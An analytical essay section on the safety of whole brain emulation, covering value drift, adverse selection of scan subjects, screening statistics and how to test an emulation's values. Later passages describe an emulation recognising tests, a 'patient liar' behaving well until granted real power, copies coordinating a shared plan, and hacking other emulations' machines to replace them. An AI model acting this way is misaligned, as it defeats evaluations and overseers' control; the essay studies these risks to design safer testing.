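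Hanson's objections are strong against the idea of a single worldwide superorganism, but they do less to remove the worry about values. He accepts that workers in the same trade will often be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that this will help them coordinate somewhat better. He also expects some selection for emulations that accept such terms peacefully, though much less than a superorganism would need. Both writers therefore expect a market to favour emulations that object to their own deletion less than most people would, but they disagree about how far this would go. This matters for safety because someone who is untroubled by being deleted may be equally untroubled by deleting others.

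A project with no rivals does not have to give in to any of this and can keep an emulation that is slow, moody and attached to its life. The pressure begins when a second project appears, or when the first starts renting out copies and finds that customers prefer some versions to others.

### When a change in values is a fault

Changes in values are not always harmful, and most adults are glad that they no longer hold all the opinions they held at sixteen. Advocates of uploading answer the worry about value drift by arguing that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed, so an emulation that develops over centuries may simply be maturing.

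One critic guesses that about 70% of that endorsement is the near-tautology that people value what they now value, and that another 20% is the habit of justifying our own past. That leaves perhaps 10% for cases in which the earlier self would have agreed if asked. These figures are not measurements, but the objection is sound. An emulation that had become callous would consider its former scruples sentimental and report that it was happier without them. Its approval would result from the change, so it cannot be evidence that the change was good.

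Emulation makes a better test possible, which is to ask the earlier self. A project could restart the state it saved on the first day, show it what its successor has become and ask what it thinks. The successor might even welcome the conversation if it kept the attachment to its past self that advocates expect. The critic can imagine a version of himself after several hundred years that he would find horrifying and would no longer regard as himself.

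The earlier self is not always right, though. The same critic suggests that at five you would have wanted your adult income spent on sweets and toys. The advocate he was arguing with answers that children are not yet complete agents and that values settle down after that. But a man who despised foreigners at thirty and was ashamed of it at sixty would also fail the test, even though he had changed for the better, because his younger self would be disgusted by him.

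Value safety depends on how an emulation's values affect everyone else, not on whether its earlier and later selves agree. An emulation might dismay its earlier self by losing its religious faith or its love of chess, yet be no more dangerous than before. A change that both selves approve of can still be dangerous. Shulman points out that a woman who is about to be copied, and who cares equally about all her future copies, has a reason to make them care equally about each other. Both she and her copies would approve of this change, and it would prevent the quarrel over the house that divided BioDave and DigiDave. But it would also produce a large group of fast minds devoted to one another, without anyone outside the group having been consulted.

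## Choosing whom to scan

If a project chose whom to scan without considering safety, the likely candidates would still not be a random sample of humanity. Economists use the term adverse selection for a process that attracts people who are less suitable than average. For example, an insurer that charges everyone the same price attracts people who expect to make claims. Emulation would have a similar problem if the people most willing to be the first subject, or most useful to the project, were also less fit than most to hold the power they might gain.

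### Who would end up in the scanner

Healthy people who would let a project destroy their brains for a copy that may not work are probably unusually willing to take risks. If the emulation is to improve itself by trial and error, the subject must also not be horrified by damaged copies. Both selection effects are harmful because they filter out people who would hesitate before doing something irreversible.

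If the volunteer is dying, however, we could infer little about their appetite for risk from the decision, because someone with six weeks to live gives up very little by accepting a procedure that may fail. Some people expect the first customers to be rich, terminally ill and living in countries that permit euthanasia. That would select for wealth and a strong wish to go on living, neither of which is obviously dangerous.

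In the economy of copied workers that Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, employers would choose whom to scan. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects all the emulations to be copies of a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, most of whom would be among the most productive people alive.

Selecting for productivity is not adverse in itself, since being an excellent tax lawyer doesn't make someone more likely to abuse power. But much depends on how employers identify productive people. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, suggest that psychopathic and narcissistic traits may help people negotiate, motivate staff and win approval, and that people with these traits may be overrepresented among business leaders. Keltner's finding that considerate people are more likely to gain power suggests otherwise. If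 Althaus and Baumann are right, recruiting engineers would be roughly neutral and recruiting chief executives would be adverse.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson answered in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and found no such claim about modern jobs in any of them. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan argued that employers could select for docile personalities and would then have little reason to fear an organised rebellion.

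An emulation selected for docility is unlikely to seize power for itself, but it would also be unlikely to refuse a terrible order. Its owners' values would then matter more than its own, and nobody would have screened the owners.

Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with values and views about personal identity that let them accept the deletion of individual copies. Selecting for this acceptance could make the emulation's values safer or less safe, because it is an attitude shared by people who would die for strangers and fanatics who would die for a cause.

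On the other hand, the early subjects might be more careful than average if the first volunteers were people who became interested in emulation through worry about AI, as many of its enthusiasts did. The programme in Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) includes talks on AI alignment and AI strategy alongside those on microscopes and computing power. The link between enthusiasm for emulation and worry about AI could weaken, though, once emulation existed and attracted a wider public. People who worry about AI tend to like the idea of uploading, but its supporters in general may mostly want to live for ever. Nor does worrying about AI make someone trustworthy. A volunteer who is convinced that only he can prevent a catastrophe has the sort of sincere belief that Yudkowsky's account of corruption would predict.

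### What surveys show about supporters of uploading

Nobody has surveyed real volunteers, but in *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) asked 1,007 English-speaking adults to read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one and copy his mind to a computer, where he wakes up as his body falls limp. The participants then judged whether he had acted rightly. They had already answered questions about their own personalities, including psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which is a cold readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends.

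Approval of the scientist's decision correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism and at 0.15 with psychopathy, but not with narcissism. The team had predicted the link with psychopathy before collecting the data, but it weakened when they revised their statistical model. The link with Machiavellianism held up better, but it came from an unplanned analysis. People who approve of a stranger's decision also would not necessarily volunteer themselves.

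A correlation of 0.18 is small, but it has more effect at the extremes, where volunteers come from. Suppose that Machiavellianism and approval of uploading both follow a bell curve, and that the most Machiavellian 2% of people are the dangerous ones. They would then make up about 4% of the tenth of the population that approves of uploading most strongly, and 5 or 6% of the most enthusiastic hundredth. The correlation could therefore double or nearly triple the share of dangerous people among volunteers. The real effect could be smaller, since few people who score high on a questionnaire are a danger to the world, or larger, if the prospect of power attracts Machiavellian people more than the story did.

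### What a project might look for

A careful project would set its own criteria. Althaus and Baumann want it to screen for malevolence, which they define as high levels of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism. They think a malevolent first subject could be disastrous for humanity's long-term future because the earliest emulations would have so much influence over what followed. Shulman hopes to make early emulations more benevolent through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation". Both proposals make sense, but Ruth, the pharmacist who would drug a country's water out of love, has no malice and would easily pass a test for it.

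People who worry that an emulation would modify itself carelessly would also select for caution. But a cautious person would probably refuse a fatal and untested procedure. A project that needs a healthy volunteer must therefore find someone who would accept the scan and still be careful as an emulation.

Stability matters for a similar reason. If a subject's motives hold steady, overseers can predict what a copy will want next year from what it wants today. Dai's worries about sincere moral error are a reason to want philosophical competence too, but competence conflicts with stability because it includes a willingness to give up a conviction when the argument against it is good enough. A copy that never gives up a conviction will resist clever nonsense but keep any mistakes that were in the scan. If it always accepts whichever argument seems best, it may come to believe whatever the cleverest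 speaker argues for.

The experiments on power suggest that the subject should also be someone who resists its effects. This criterion is the hardest to apply, because a project cannot observe such resistance in people who have never had power, and most people who have had power wanted it. The people who want power least are also the most likely to turn the project down.

More of a good trait is not always better. In discussing genetic selection, Althaus and Baumann point out that very trusting people are easy to exploit. They also fear that a government might breed out rebelliousness and independence by calling them "antisocial tendencies", making extreme totalitarianism possible. An emulation project could produce a population without those traits much faster by making a million copies of one obedient subject. Choosing someone with a record of refusing improper orders would be safer, although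 that person might refuse the project's orders too.

Since the aim is only to avoid catastrophe, it makes more sense for a project to exclude anyone who is clearly bad on any one criterion than to look for a saint who is best on all of them. Looking for a saint also has its own danger, which is clearest in the most detailed proposal for a first subject.

### An appointed subject

In the undated working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin starts from the pessimistic assumption that nobody can build a safe superintelligence. He concludes that the world needs a limited AI to watch for dangerous AI projects and stop them, and that a human emulation would be the safest candidate. He proposes a very large project to prepare one special person as the first subject, rather than using whoever happened to donate a brain to science, who would probably be a random old man.

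This person would study science, moral philosophy and AI safety for years and pass many tests. The candidate would have to be selfless and "copy-positive", meaning content to exist as many copies that operators often restart. After the training, doctors would kill the candidate and scan the brain as soon as possible. If the emulation passed further tests, it would police the world's AI and work on problems such as ageing. Turchin doubts that Western societies would accept such a sacrifice. He suggests presenting it as a journey into the unknown, like the first space flights, and thinks a country such as China might allow it.

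Turchin says that he knows of no ideal candidate, and that anyone who looked ideal might be a psychopath, so the search would suffer from a "winner's curse". The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the candidate with the best score may be the one whose score most overstates their suitability.

The rewards Turchin lists for the subject make this worse: immortality, some degree of global power and eternal fame (or hatred). Althaus and Baumann describe Machiavellian people as obsessed with power or wealth, and narcissistic people as obsessed with fame or power, so these rewards would appeal strongly to the people a project should most want to avoid. The long training might expose some of them, because it is hard to keep up an act for years, but it would also give a patient liar years to find out what the examiners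 wanted.

Turchin also considers a secret military project that scans a dying member of the armed forces. Secrecy would avoid the lure of fame. But a soldier's habit of obedience would raise the problem of docility again, and no outsiders could question the project's choice of subject.

### Subjects who are already dead

Another proposal is to scan brains that cryonics organisations have already frozen. These organisations preserve people after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Using these brains avoids the moral and legal difficulty of cutting up a living person's brain. It also removes much of the selection for reckless volunteers, because people who are already dead risk much less by going first.

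Some supporters would like cautious people to be scanned first. Cryonics members who worry about AI could ask for early revival and accept a greater chance that a crude technique would destroy what remained of them. One suggestion, perhaps not entirely serious, is to hand out copies of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at cryonics conventions. But early revival is risky, so relying on volunteers would again favour people who like risk, even if their reason was unselfish. The arrangement would also fail if several groups were competing and one scanned whichever brain it could get soonest.

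The main drawback of using a frozen brain is that nobody can interview the subject. A project would have to rely on letters, records and the memories of people who knew him. One advantage is that a man who died before the project existed cannot have shaped his life to impress its examiners. But if the records didn't show, for example, how he behaved when a subordinate contradicted him, nobody could put him in that situation to find out. Poor preservation could also damage the features for which the project chose him.

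### How far screening helps

Testing candidates reduces the risk, but by how much depends heavily on who applies. Suppose that a screening process catches 80% of dangerous candidates and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. These figures are only illustrative, as are the two assumptions about applicants below. No existing test has a known accuracy for this purpose. With 10,000 candidates, the results are as follows:

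| | 2% of candidates dangerous | 10% of candidates dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous candidates | 200 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous candidates who pass | 40 | 200 |
| Safe candidates who pass | 8,820 | 8,100 |
| Dangerous share of those who pass | 0.45% | 2.4% |

If 2% of people are dangerous and the applicants are typical of the population, screening lowers the risk of choosing a dangerous person from 2% to about 0.45%. If adverse selection raises the dangerous share of applicants to 10%, the risk after screening is 2.4%, slightly higher than if the project had picked someone at random from the whole population without screening. The way a project advertises the job could therefore cancel out the benefit of a rigorous selection process.

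The survey correlation gives an intermediate case. If 4% of applicants were dangerous, about 0.9% of those who passed screening would be. That is twice the figure for ordinary people but well below the 4% expected without screening.

Repeating the tests helps only if a later round detects something the earlier ones missed. If each round had an independent chance of catching a dangerous person, a second screening of the same quality would bring the risk in the worse case down from 2.4% to about 0.5%. But Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous people have the self-control and social skill to avoid detection. If the 200 dangerous people who passed the first time were the best liars, and all of them passed again, the second round would reject another 810 safe candidates and nobody else, and the dangerous share would rise to 2.7%.

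The winner's curse can be worse still. Of the 8,860 candidates who passed in the better case, 40 were dangerous. Suppose that one safe candidate in a thousand gets a perfect score, which makes about nine people, and that half of the dangerous ones do too, because they know which answers the examiners like. Then 20 of the 29 perfect scorers are dangerous. Picking at random from everyone who passed would carry a 0.45% risk of choosing a dangerous person, while picking at random from the perfect scorers would carry a 69% risk. The exact figure depends on invented numbers, but whenever dangerous people are better than honest ones at getting top marks, it is safer to set a reasonable pass mark and draw lots.

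Screening for malevolence also misses people like Ruth. If "dangerous" includes anyone whose values would lead to catastrophe if they had great power, the share of dangerous people might be far higher than 2%.

### One subject or several

A project that scanned ten people would be more likely to include at least one dangerous person. With a risk of 2.4% for each, the chance of at least one among the ten is about 22%. But it would be very unlikely to get a dangerous majority. What matters is therefore how many dangerous subjects it would take to cause a catastrophe. If the errors in choosing them are independent, the chances are:

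| Dangerous subjects needed for a catastrophe | Chance that ten subjects include that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.15% |
| 6 (a majority) | about 1 in 27 million |

A single subject carries a risk of 2.4%. With ten subjects, the risk is much higher if any one of them can do great harm alone, about the same if great harm takes two of them, and far lower if it takes three or more.

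Human societies usually restrain their worst members because each person has only one body and limited reach. An emulation that could copy itself would not have this limit. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon warns that the copies of one person could take over by economic means or by hacking. An emulation that broke into the machines running other emulations could replace those emulations with copies of itself, perhaps without anybody noticing.

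The arrangements between the people scanned therefore matter more than their number. Suppose each of the ten has its own share of the hardware, all of them run at the same speed, and no one can start a new copy without the others' agreement. A dangerous member would then need accomplices and would have to recruit them in front of people who could react in time. But if any of the ten has a password that works on all the machines, that member could act alone, and scanning more people only gives the project more chances to choose someone dangerous.

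Errors in selection may not be independent, either. The same examiners would tend to miss the same things in all ten candidates, and a sect or political movement might put forward several of its members. In the extreme case, where the screening works for all the subjects or for none, the chance of a dangerous majority is 2.4%, no lower than the risk with a single subject. To benefit from scanning several people, a project would have to recruit them from different places and have separate teams assess them by different methods.

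The table also assumes that the safe members resist. Althaus and Baumann observe that malevolent people often charm their friends and colleagues, so one skilled manipulator among ten decent people might soon win some of them over. Different decent people might be harder to charm all at once than ten copies of one person, because the copies would all have the same weakness.

Turchin would prefer an "AI-council" of different minds to a single "AI-president", but he also notes that humans are used to having one ruler and that many copies of one person might be enough. A council would take longer to agree, which could delay an urgent decision, but its disagreements would also make it harder for one person's mistaken conviction to become policy.

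A project could get some of the benefit without running a council by scanning ten people, studying all the emulations under tight limits, and then choosing one. The risk of choosing a dangerous one would depend on how good the tests were, as it does with living candidates, but the project could compare the emulations themselves.

### Whether others would accept the choice

A group chosen for safety would be very unrepresentative of humanity. People who are good at philosophy are less often religious than others, so selecting for philosophical skill would probably produce a largely atheist group. The volunteers would also be less religious than most people. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, another study with 1,007 participants, found that approval of uploading was lowest among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their own existence mattered.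 In the study by Laakasuo and colleagues, conservatives approved less than liberals, and people who are easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less than others.

Any subject the project selects would take a side in existing disagreements. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, observes that uploads are not aligned with humans or with one another, because humans are not aligned with other humans. The first emulation might be someone everyone agrees is kind, honest and restrained, but who regards religious schooling as a minor form of child abuse. Religious believers could accept all of the project's test results and still object to giving that person any power over the future, because the project would seem to them to have picked someone who shares its own views and called that safe.

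Such objections could also make the project more dangerous. A government that saw the first emulation as an agent of its opponents would have a reason to rush to build its own, or to attack. A less admirable subject whom most people accepted might therefore be safer.

A public procedure such as an election could choose the first group, but an election might bring adverse selection back. Althaus and Baumann report that experts rate politicians with autocratic tendencies, many of whom won majorities, as having more of the dark traits than the average politician. They add that the experts may be biased. Voters also tend to overlook the misdeeds of people on their own side, and an election requires candidates who want the position enough to campaign for it.

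Drawing lots would avoid campaigns. Althaus and Baumann note that randomly selected officials are as likely to be malevolent as the general population, which may be better than what fierce competition produces. A country could combine a lottery with screening. It would first publish the criteria and the pass mark, then draw names in proportion to region, age and belief. It would use the tests only to exclude people, and draw the final ten by lot from those who passed. With the earlier figures, those ten would have a 4.4% chance of including at least one dangerous person, compared with 22% for volunteers, and about a 0.09% chance of including two or more.

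Those figures assume that the people drawn agree to be scanned, but most would refuse if the scan would kill them next month. If only one person in a hundred agreed, the group would again be enthusiasts, and the survey correlation suggests that dangerous people might be nearly three times as common among them as in the population. Far more people might agree to a scan after a natural death, as many now agree to donate their organs. The lottery could then draw from those who had registered and since died. That would weaken the self-selection, but the project would have to wait for its subjects to die and could not interview them again before the scan.

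A lottery also gives up most of what Turchin wanted. It can keep out many malevolent people and give outsiders a reason to accept the result, but most of the people it selected would be ordinary, with no training in moral philosophy and no record of handling power well. A public body could raise the pass mark to require more philosophical skill or restraint, but each added requirement would make the group less representative and revive the argument about who had set the test. There may be no group that is qualified enough for the task and also representative enough to satisfy other people. A project that has less trust in its subjects to use power well has to rely more on arrangements that stop any one of them from using it alone.

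## Checking the values in a scan

After choosing a subject, a project still has to find out what values the emulation will have. It can run a test of fidelity, which checks whether the copy matches the subject, or a test of values, which checks whether the copy's values are safe. A copy can pass the test of fidelity and still be unsafe if the subject's own values are bad, as a perfect copy of a swindler would be.

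Fidelity matters even to someone who cares only about values. If the emulation fails its fidelity tests, the project has to ignore most of what it knew about the subject and judge the emulation by its behaviour.

### Comparing the copy with the subject

Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a quantity, measured by how closely a model's predictions match a biological reference. Researchers can fit the model to some recordings of a brain and see whether it predicts the rest. They can also give it a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* mentions a simple version for worms, in which researchers teach a worm where to forage, upload it, and see whether the copy remembers.

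The dialogue also describes the "neural pretty printer", Sandberg's idea for testing the scanning method itself. Engineers would start with an artificial network whose computation they know, disguise it as a model of realistic brain tissue and produce a fake scan of it. If their software could not recover the original computation from the fake scan, they would have no reason to trust it with a real scan. The test's weakness is that the fake tissue would contain only the features its designers know about.

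For a human subject, a project would have to collect the comparison data before the scan destroyed the brain. It could ask the subject several thousand questions about her memories and what she would do in various situations, seal her answers, and later put the same questions to the emulation. People do not always give the same answers twice, as the Dutch survey of values found, so she should answer everything twice, some months apart. The project should expect the emulation's answers to match hers about as closely as her two sets of answers matched each other.

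Such a test would be much better at catching lost memories than lost scruples. A question about the name of Anna's first teacher has one right answer, but her answer to a moral question may depend on her mood. The test would also have to run for months, because an emulation like hers matches its subject at first and changes slowly.

### What the subject's life and test scores reveal

The best evidence about the subject's values is probably what she did when the stakes were real and nobody was assessing her. A project could look at how she treated employees, whether she repaid debts that nobody could enforce, and what she did when she turned out to be wrong. It should speak to people she did not nominate, especially former subordinates and others who had little power over her, because friends have mostly seen how she treats equals. However, this evidence covers only the situations she happened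 to face, and it leaves out any misconduct she managed to hide.

Employers have long tried to measure honesty directly with integrity tests, questionnaires meant to predict theft, absenteeism and other misconduct at work. Psychologists judge such a test by its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and what they later do. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies and found a coefficient of 0.32 for misconduct, after correcting for errors in measuring the misconduct. The coefficient was 0.42 for misconduct that employees reported themselves, 0.15 for misconduct in employee records and 0.11 for misconduct reported by other people.

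Records and colleagues miss a lot of misconduct, which would make the lower figures too low. But someone who admits to petty theft on a test may just be more willing than others to admit to it on a second form, which would make the 0.42 too high. If a test predicted nothing, 10% of its top-scoring tenth would be among the worst-behaved tenth of staff. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, a coefficient of 0.15 would reduce that to about 6%, and one of 0.32 to about 3%. That is a useful improvement for a company hiring cashiers, but a project choosing one subject needs a much smaller chance of error.

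These figures are in dispute. An earlier review, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, used 665 coefficients and put the validity for supervisors' ratings of job performance at 0.41, whereas Van Iddekinge and colleagues found 0.15 for job performance. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran, from the earlier team, replied in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012) that the newer analysis covered only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) answered that only about 30% of the earlier studies Van Iddekinge's team could obtain met its standards. Whoever is right, the newer analysis gives buyers a reason for caution, because studies by the tests' publishers gave an average validity of 0.27 for job performance,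 and studies by other people gave 0.12.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that hiring tests are still useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. According to SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, the same work suggested that structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, may be the best predictor. A project could likewise ask each of a subject's acquaintances the same questions. But all this research concerns how people perform in ordinary jobs, not how they behave with great power.

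Candidates can also fake their answers. Rosse, a management researcher, cites a review in which people told to make a good impression raised their scores by nearly half a standard deviation, enough to move an average person above about two-thirds of the population. Real applicants seem to exaggerate less. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) found smaller differences between applicants and other people than experiments had found when people were told to fake.

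One defence against faking is a forced-choice test, which makes people choose between statements that sound about equally flattering. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, found that this helps, but how much depends heavily on the format. Faking raised conscientiousness scores by 0.49 standard deviations in one format and by 1.27 in another, and a rise of 1.27 would move an average person into roughly the top tenth.

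The tests are still of some use when people fake their answers. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated groups in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments* and found that the average difference in validity was as small as 0.05 for some traits. But an average over ordinary applicants is weak evidence about the rare candidate who wants control of the first emulation and is willing to prepare for years to get it.

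### Looking for values in an unrun scan

It would be safest to read the subject's values from the scan before running the emulation. Research on living brains gives some idea of how hard that would be. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, 2022) used data from about 50,000 people to test how well brain scanners can detect differences in cognitive ability and mental health. They measured cortical thickness and how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together at rest.

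In the main analysis of 3,928 children, the median correlation between a brain feature and a psychological measure was 0.01. Only 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that was replicated in a second group was 0.16. With samples of 25 people, about the usual size in the field, a correlation could be off by as much as 0.52 in either direction, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions by chance. Even with almost 2,000 people in each group, only 25% of significant findings appeared again in the second group.

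Predictions improve when software combines many brain features. The best correlation Marek and colleagues obtained this way was 0.39, for intelligence based on accumulated knowledge. Mental health was harder to predict than ability, and the team did not study moral values. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that studies that combine features can give repeatable results without thousands of people. But a repeatable result can still be too weak for a project that has to judge one person.

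The results for personality are worse. *Weak and unstable prediction of personality from the structural connectome* (Rauland, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used scans of 426 people to map the large bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. The researchers tried 3,420 combinations of methods and settings to predict five standard personality traits. A few combinations reached a correlation above 0.2, but most were close to zero, and the researchers concluded that these maps cannot predict personality scores. The same methods predicted cognitive ability noticeably better, so faulty software probably doesn't explain the poor results for personality.

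Newer work has not changed the picture much. Bailey, Pacheco and Smillie (2025), in *Cortical travelling waves relate to variation in personality traits*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 300 people and linked waves moving across the cortex to agreeableness and openness. This is promising because agreeableness includes compassion. But Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026), in *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, describe difficulties in trying to repeat an earlier study of personality and brain activity. *Robust sex differences in regional gray matter volume*, a study of young adults, refers to the link between personality and the volume of brain regions "insofar as it is detectable at all".

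Unlike all these measurements, a scan for emulation would contain no brain activity, which the project would have to record while the subject was alive. But it would show individual synapses, whereas Rauland and colleagues divided the cortex into at most 210 regions. Values could be visible in the synapses but not at this coarser scale, so the failures with brain scanners are not evidence that values are missing from the wiring.

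A detailed scan would be difficult to interpret. To learn which patterns of synapses go with honesty, researchers would need detailed scans of many people whose honesty they had already measured. Marek and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, or 9,500 after correcting for the number of correlations tested. At $4 billion a brain, the 2026 memo's estimate for the gel method, scanning 2,200 brains would cost $8.8 trillion. Detailed scans might reveal much stronger correlations and so require far fewer brains, but nobody has yet scanned a whole human brain in this much detail.

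Nobody can yet read an ordinary memory from wiring either. Carboncopies helps run a programme that will eventually award $100,000 for the first demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from static brain data. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 46% agreed that someone with enough scientific knowledge could read at least one specific memory from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, including its molecules, and 32% disagreed. When asked how likely a well-preserved brain was to still contain enough information for this, respondents gave answers that clustered around 75% and 10%, so the median of 41% does not reflect a consensus.

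A value is probably harder to read from a scan than a memory. If scientists use software to read a rat's memory of a maze, they can check the result against the maze. If they use it to read how ready a woman is to betray a friend when she is frightened and sure she won't be caught, they have nothing comparable to check against. Her readiness may also depend on much of her brain, since she has to recognise the friend, imagine the consequences and feel the fear. The obvious way to find out what such a network would do is to run it in that situation, but that means testing an emulation rather than reading a scan.

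### Testing a running copy

Shulman proposed that owners could get a clear picture of copies' loyalties by putting them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while directly observing the emulation software. This was meant to let a group of related emulations trust its own members.

A loyal emulation does not necessarily have good values. A tyrant could use tests of loyalty to find a perfectly loyal secret police. A project concerned with everyone else's safety would have to test different things, such as whether the emulation obeys an order to harm outsiders. People who do not share the project's interests should help write these tests.

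Emulation allows much better experiments than psychologists can do with living people. For example, an emulation of Ruth, the pharmacist, could work in a simulated shop where a confused customer refuses his tablets and there is a bowl of soup on the counter. In one version, the shop's records would show that somebody had taken the drug from the shelf, and in the other they would not. The operators run each version 500 times, resetting the emulation after every run. Suppose it drugs the soup twice in the first version and 40 times in the second. That difference is far too large to be chance, and since nothing else changed, the risk of discovery must have deterred it. The living Ruth could take such a test only once, because she would remember it.

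A computer given the same starting state, events and simulated noise will produce the same result every time, so running a test 500 times is informative only if something varies between runs. The operators have to change the noise for each run, as it would vary in a living brain, and count how often each outcome occurs.

They could also record the activity of every simulated neuron. If two runs begin identically and only one ends with drugged soup, they can look for the moment the runs diverged, restart the emulation just before it and change the activity they suspect. This would show whether that activity causes the behaviour or only accompanies it. Marek and colleagues recommend a similar approach to neuroscientists, because studies that follow one person or intervene in the brain tend to find larger effects than studies comparing thousands of people.

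Recordings of human neurons show how much a complete record might add. *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* describes decoding what people remember of a video episode from neurons recorded while they watched it. Only 37 of the 626 recorded cells responded selectively to particular characters. Electrodes can reach only a small number of cells, which limited the decoding, but an emulation would not have this limit.

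With billions of neurons to choose from, software can always find some pattern that separates the good runs from the bad ones, even if the pattern is a coincidence. When Marek and colleagues used software to combine many brain features, the average correlation was 0.46 in the data the software had learned from but only 0.17 in new data. Operators would therefore have to test any supposed sign of dishonesty on runs they had not used to find it.

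### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the emulation makes 1,000 decisions in staged situations and never does anything dangerous. If each decision has the same independent chance p of going badly, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

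After 1,000 trials without a failure, the project can say with 95% confidence that the emulation fails no more than 0.3% of the time. More generally, the limit after n such trials is about 3/n. If the true rate is 0.3%, the emulation has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 comparable decisions.

The limit is a worst case, and the true rate may be zero. If someone began by thinking every possible failure rate equally likely, then after 1,000 clean trials they would put the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 at about 50%. Good evidence about the subject could justify more confidence than the trials alone.

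A few thousand trials would provide assurance about a fast emulation for only a short time. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation that makes ten important decisions per subjective day will make 10,000 per outside day. To be 95% confident that the chance of a failure during that outside day is below 1%, a project would need about three million trials without a failure. If each trial takes one subjective hour, one copy at that speed could finish them in 125 days. Similar assurance for a year would take about 1.1 billion trials, or 125 years for one copy, though many copies could share the work.

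Computing power could supply that many trials, but making them independent would be much harder. Whether a thousand runs count as a thousand independent trials depends on what the project wants to know. If it wants to know how often this emulation drugs the soup in this shop, runs with different noise are a fair sample. If it wants to know how the emulation would behave in the varied and strange situations it might meet later, a thousand mornings in one shop are closer to a single observation. If it wants to know whether people like Ruth make safe emulations, all the runs together are a sample of one person.

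A formula for grouped samples gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of any two trials. With 1,000 trials and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective number of trials is about 20, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 14%. Copies of one mind also share any weakness that the tests fail to trigger. If a particular flattering argument would persuade Ruth's emulation to seize control of something, it would persuade all the copies, and the tests would reveal this only if an examiner had thought of the argument.

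A clean record is also weaker evidence if the project kept adjusting the emulation until it passed. An emulation that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. If engineers adjust the software after each failure and retest it, they can expect about one version in twenty to pass even if none of the changes makes it safer. They might then believe that the last adjustment solved the problem. The remedy is to retest the version that passed on situations that nobody used while adjusting it.

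### When the emulation suspects a test

So far I have assumed that the emulation behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. But the subject will know before the scan that tests are coming, unless he died before anyone planned them, and the emulation will remember what he knew. It will wake up in an odd place, find that it can't visit anyone it knows, and conclude that it is being tested. An honest emulation would suspect this too, so suspicion isn't evidence of dishonesty.

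If the emulation recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, only the other 100 of the 1,000 trials are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 3%. The operators would not know which 100 they were. A patient liar would not need to recognise tests, because he could decide before the scan to behave perfectly until he had power that no examiner would grant in a test. All his copies would wake up with the same plan, so they could carry it out without communicating and would pass every test that did not give them real power.

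Because the examiners can reset the emulation, it meets every test for the first time, while they can learn over hundreds of runs which details make it suspicious. They might eventually build a situation in which the emulation believes it has really escaped or taken control. Deceiving a mind this extensively might not be permissible, and it could also destroy the trust of an emulation that had been honest.

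Lasting doubt about whether it is being tested could even make a dangerous emulation safer. It may never dare to seize a data centre if it can never be sure that the data centre is real. This protection would weaken as the emulation gained power, because examiners would have less and less reason to stage a test that required giving up real hardware and influence.

Observing an emulation's internal activity might reveal that it is lying even if its behaviour is perfect. Operators could ask it to lie about harmless things, such as which card it has seen, and compare its activity with that when it tells the truth. If they found a reliable difference, they could look for the same pattern when it says it doesn't want power. They could also search for activity that appears whenever it notices signs of a test, suppress that activity and see whether its behaviour changes.

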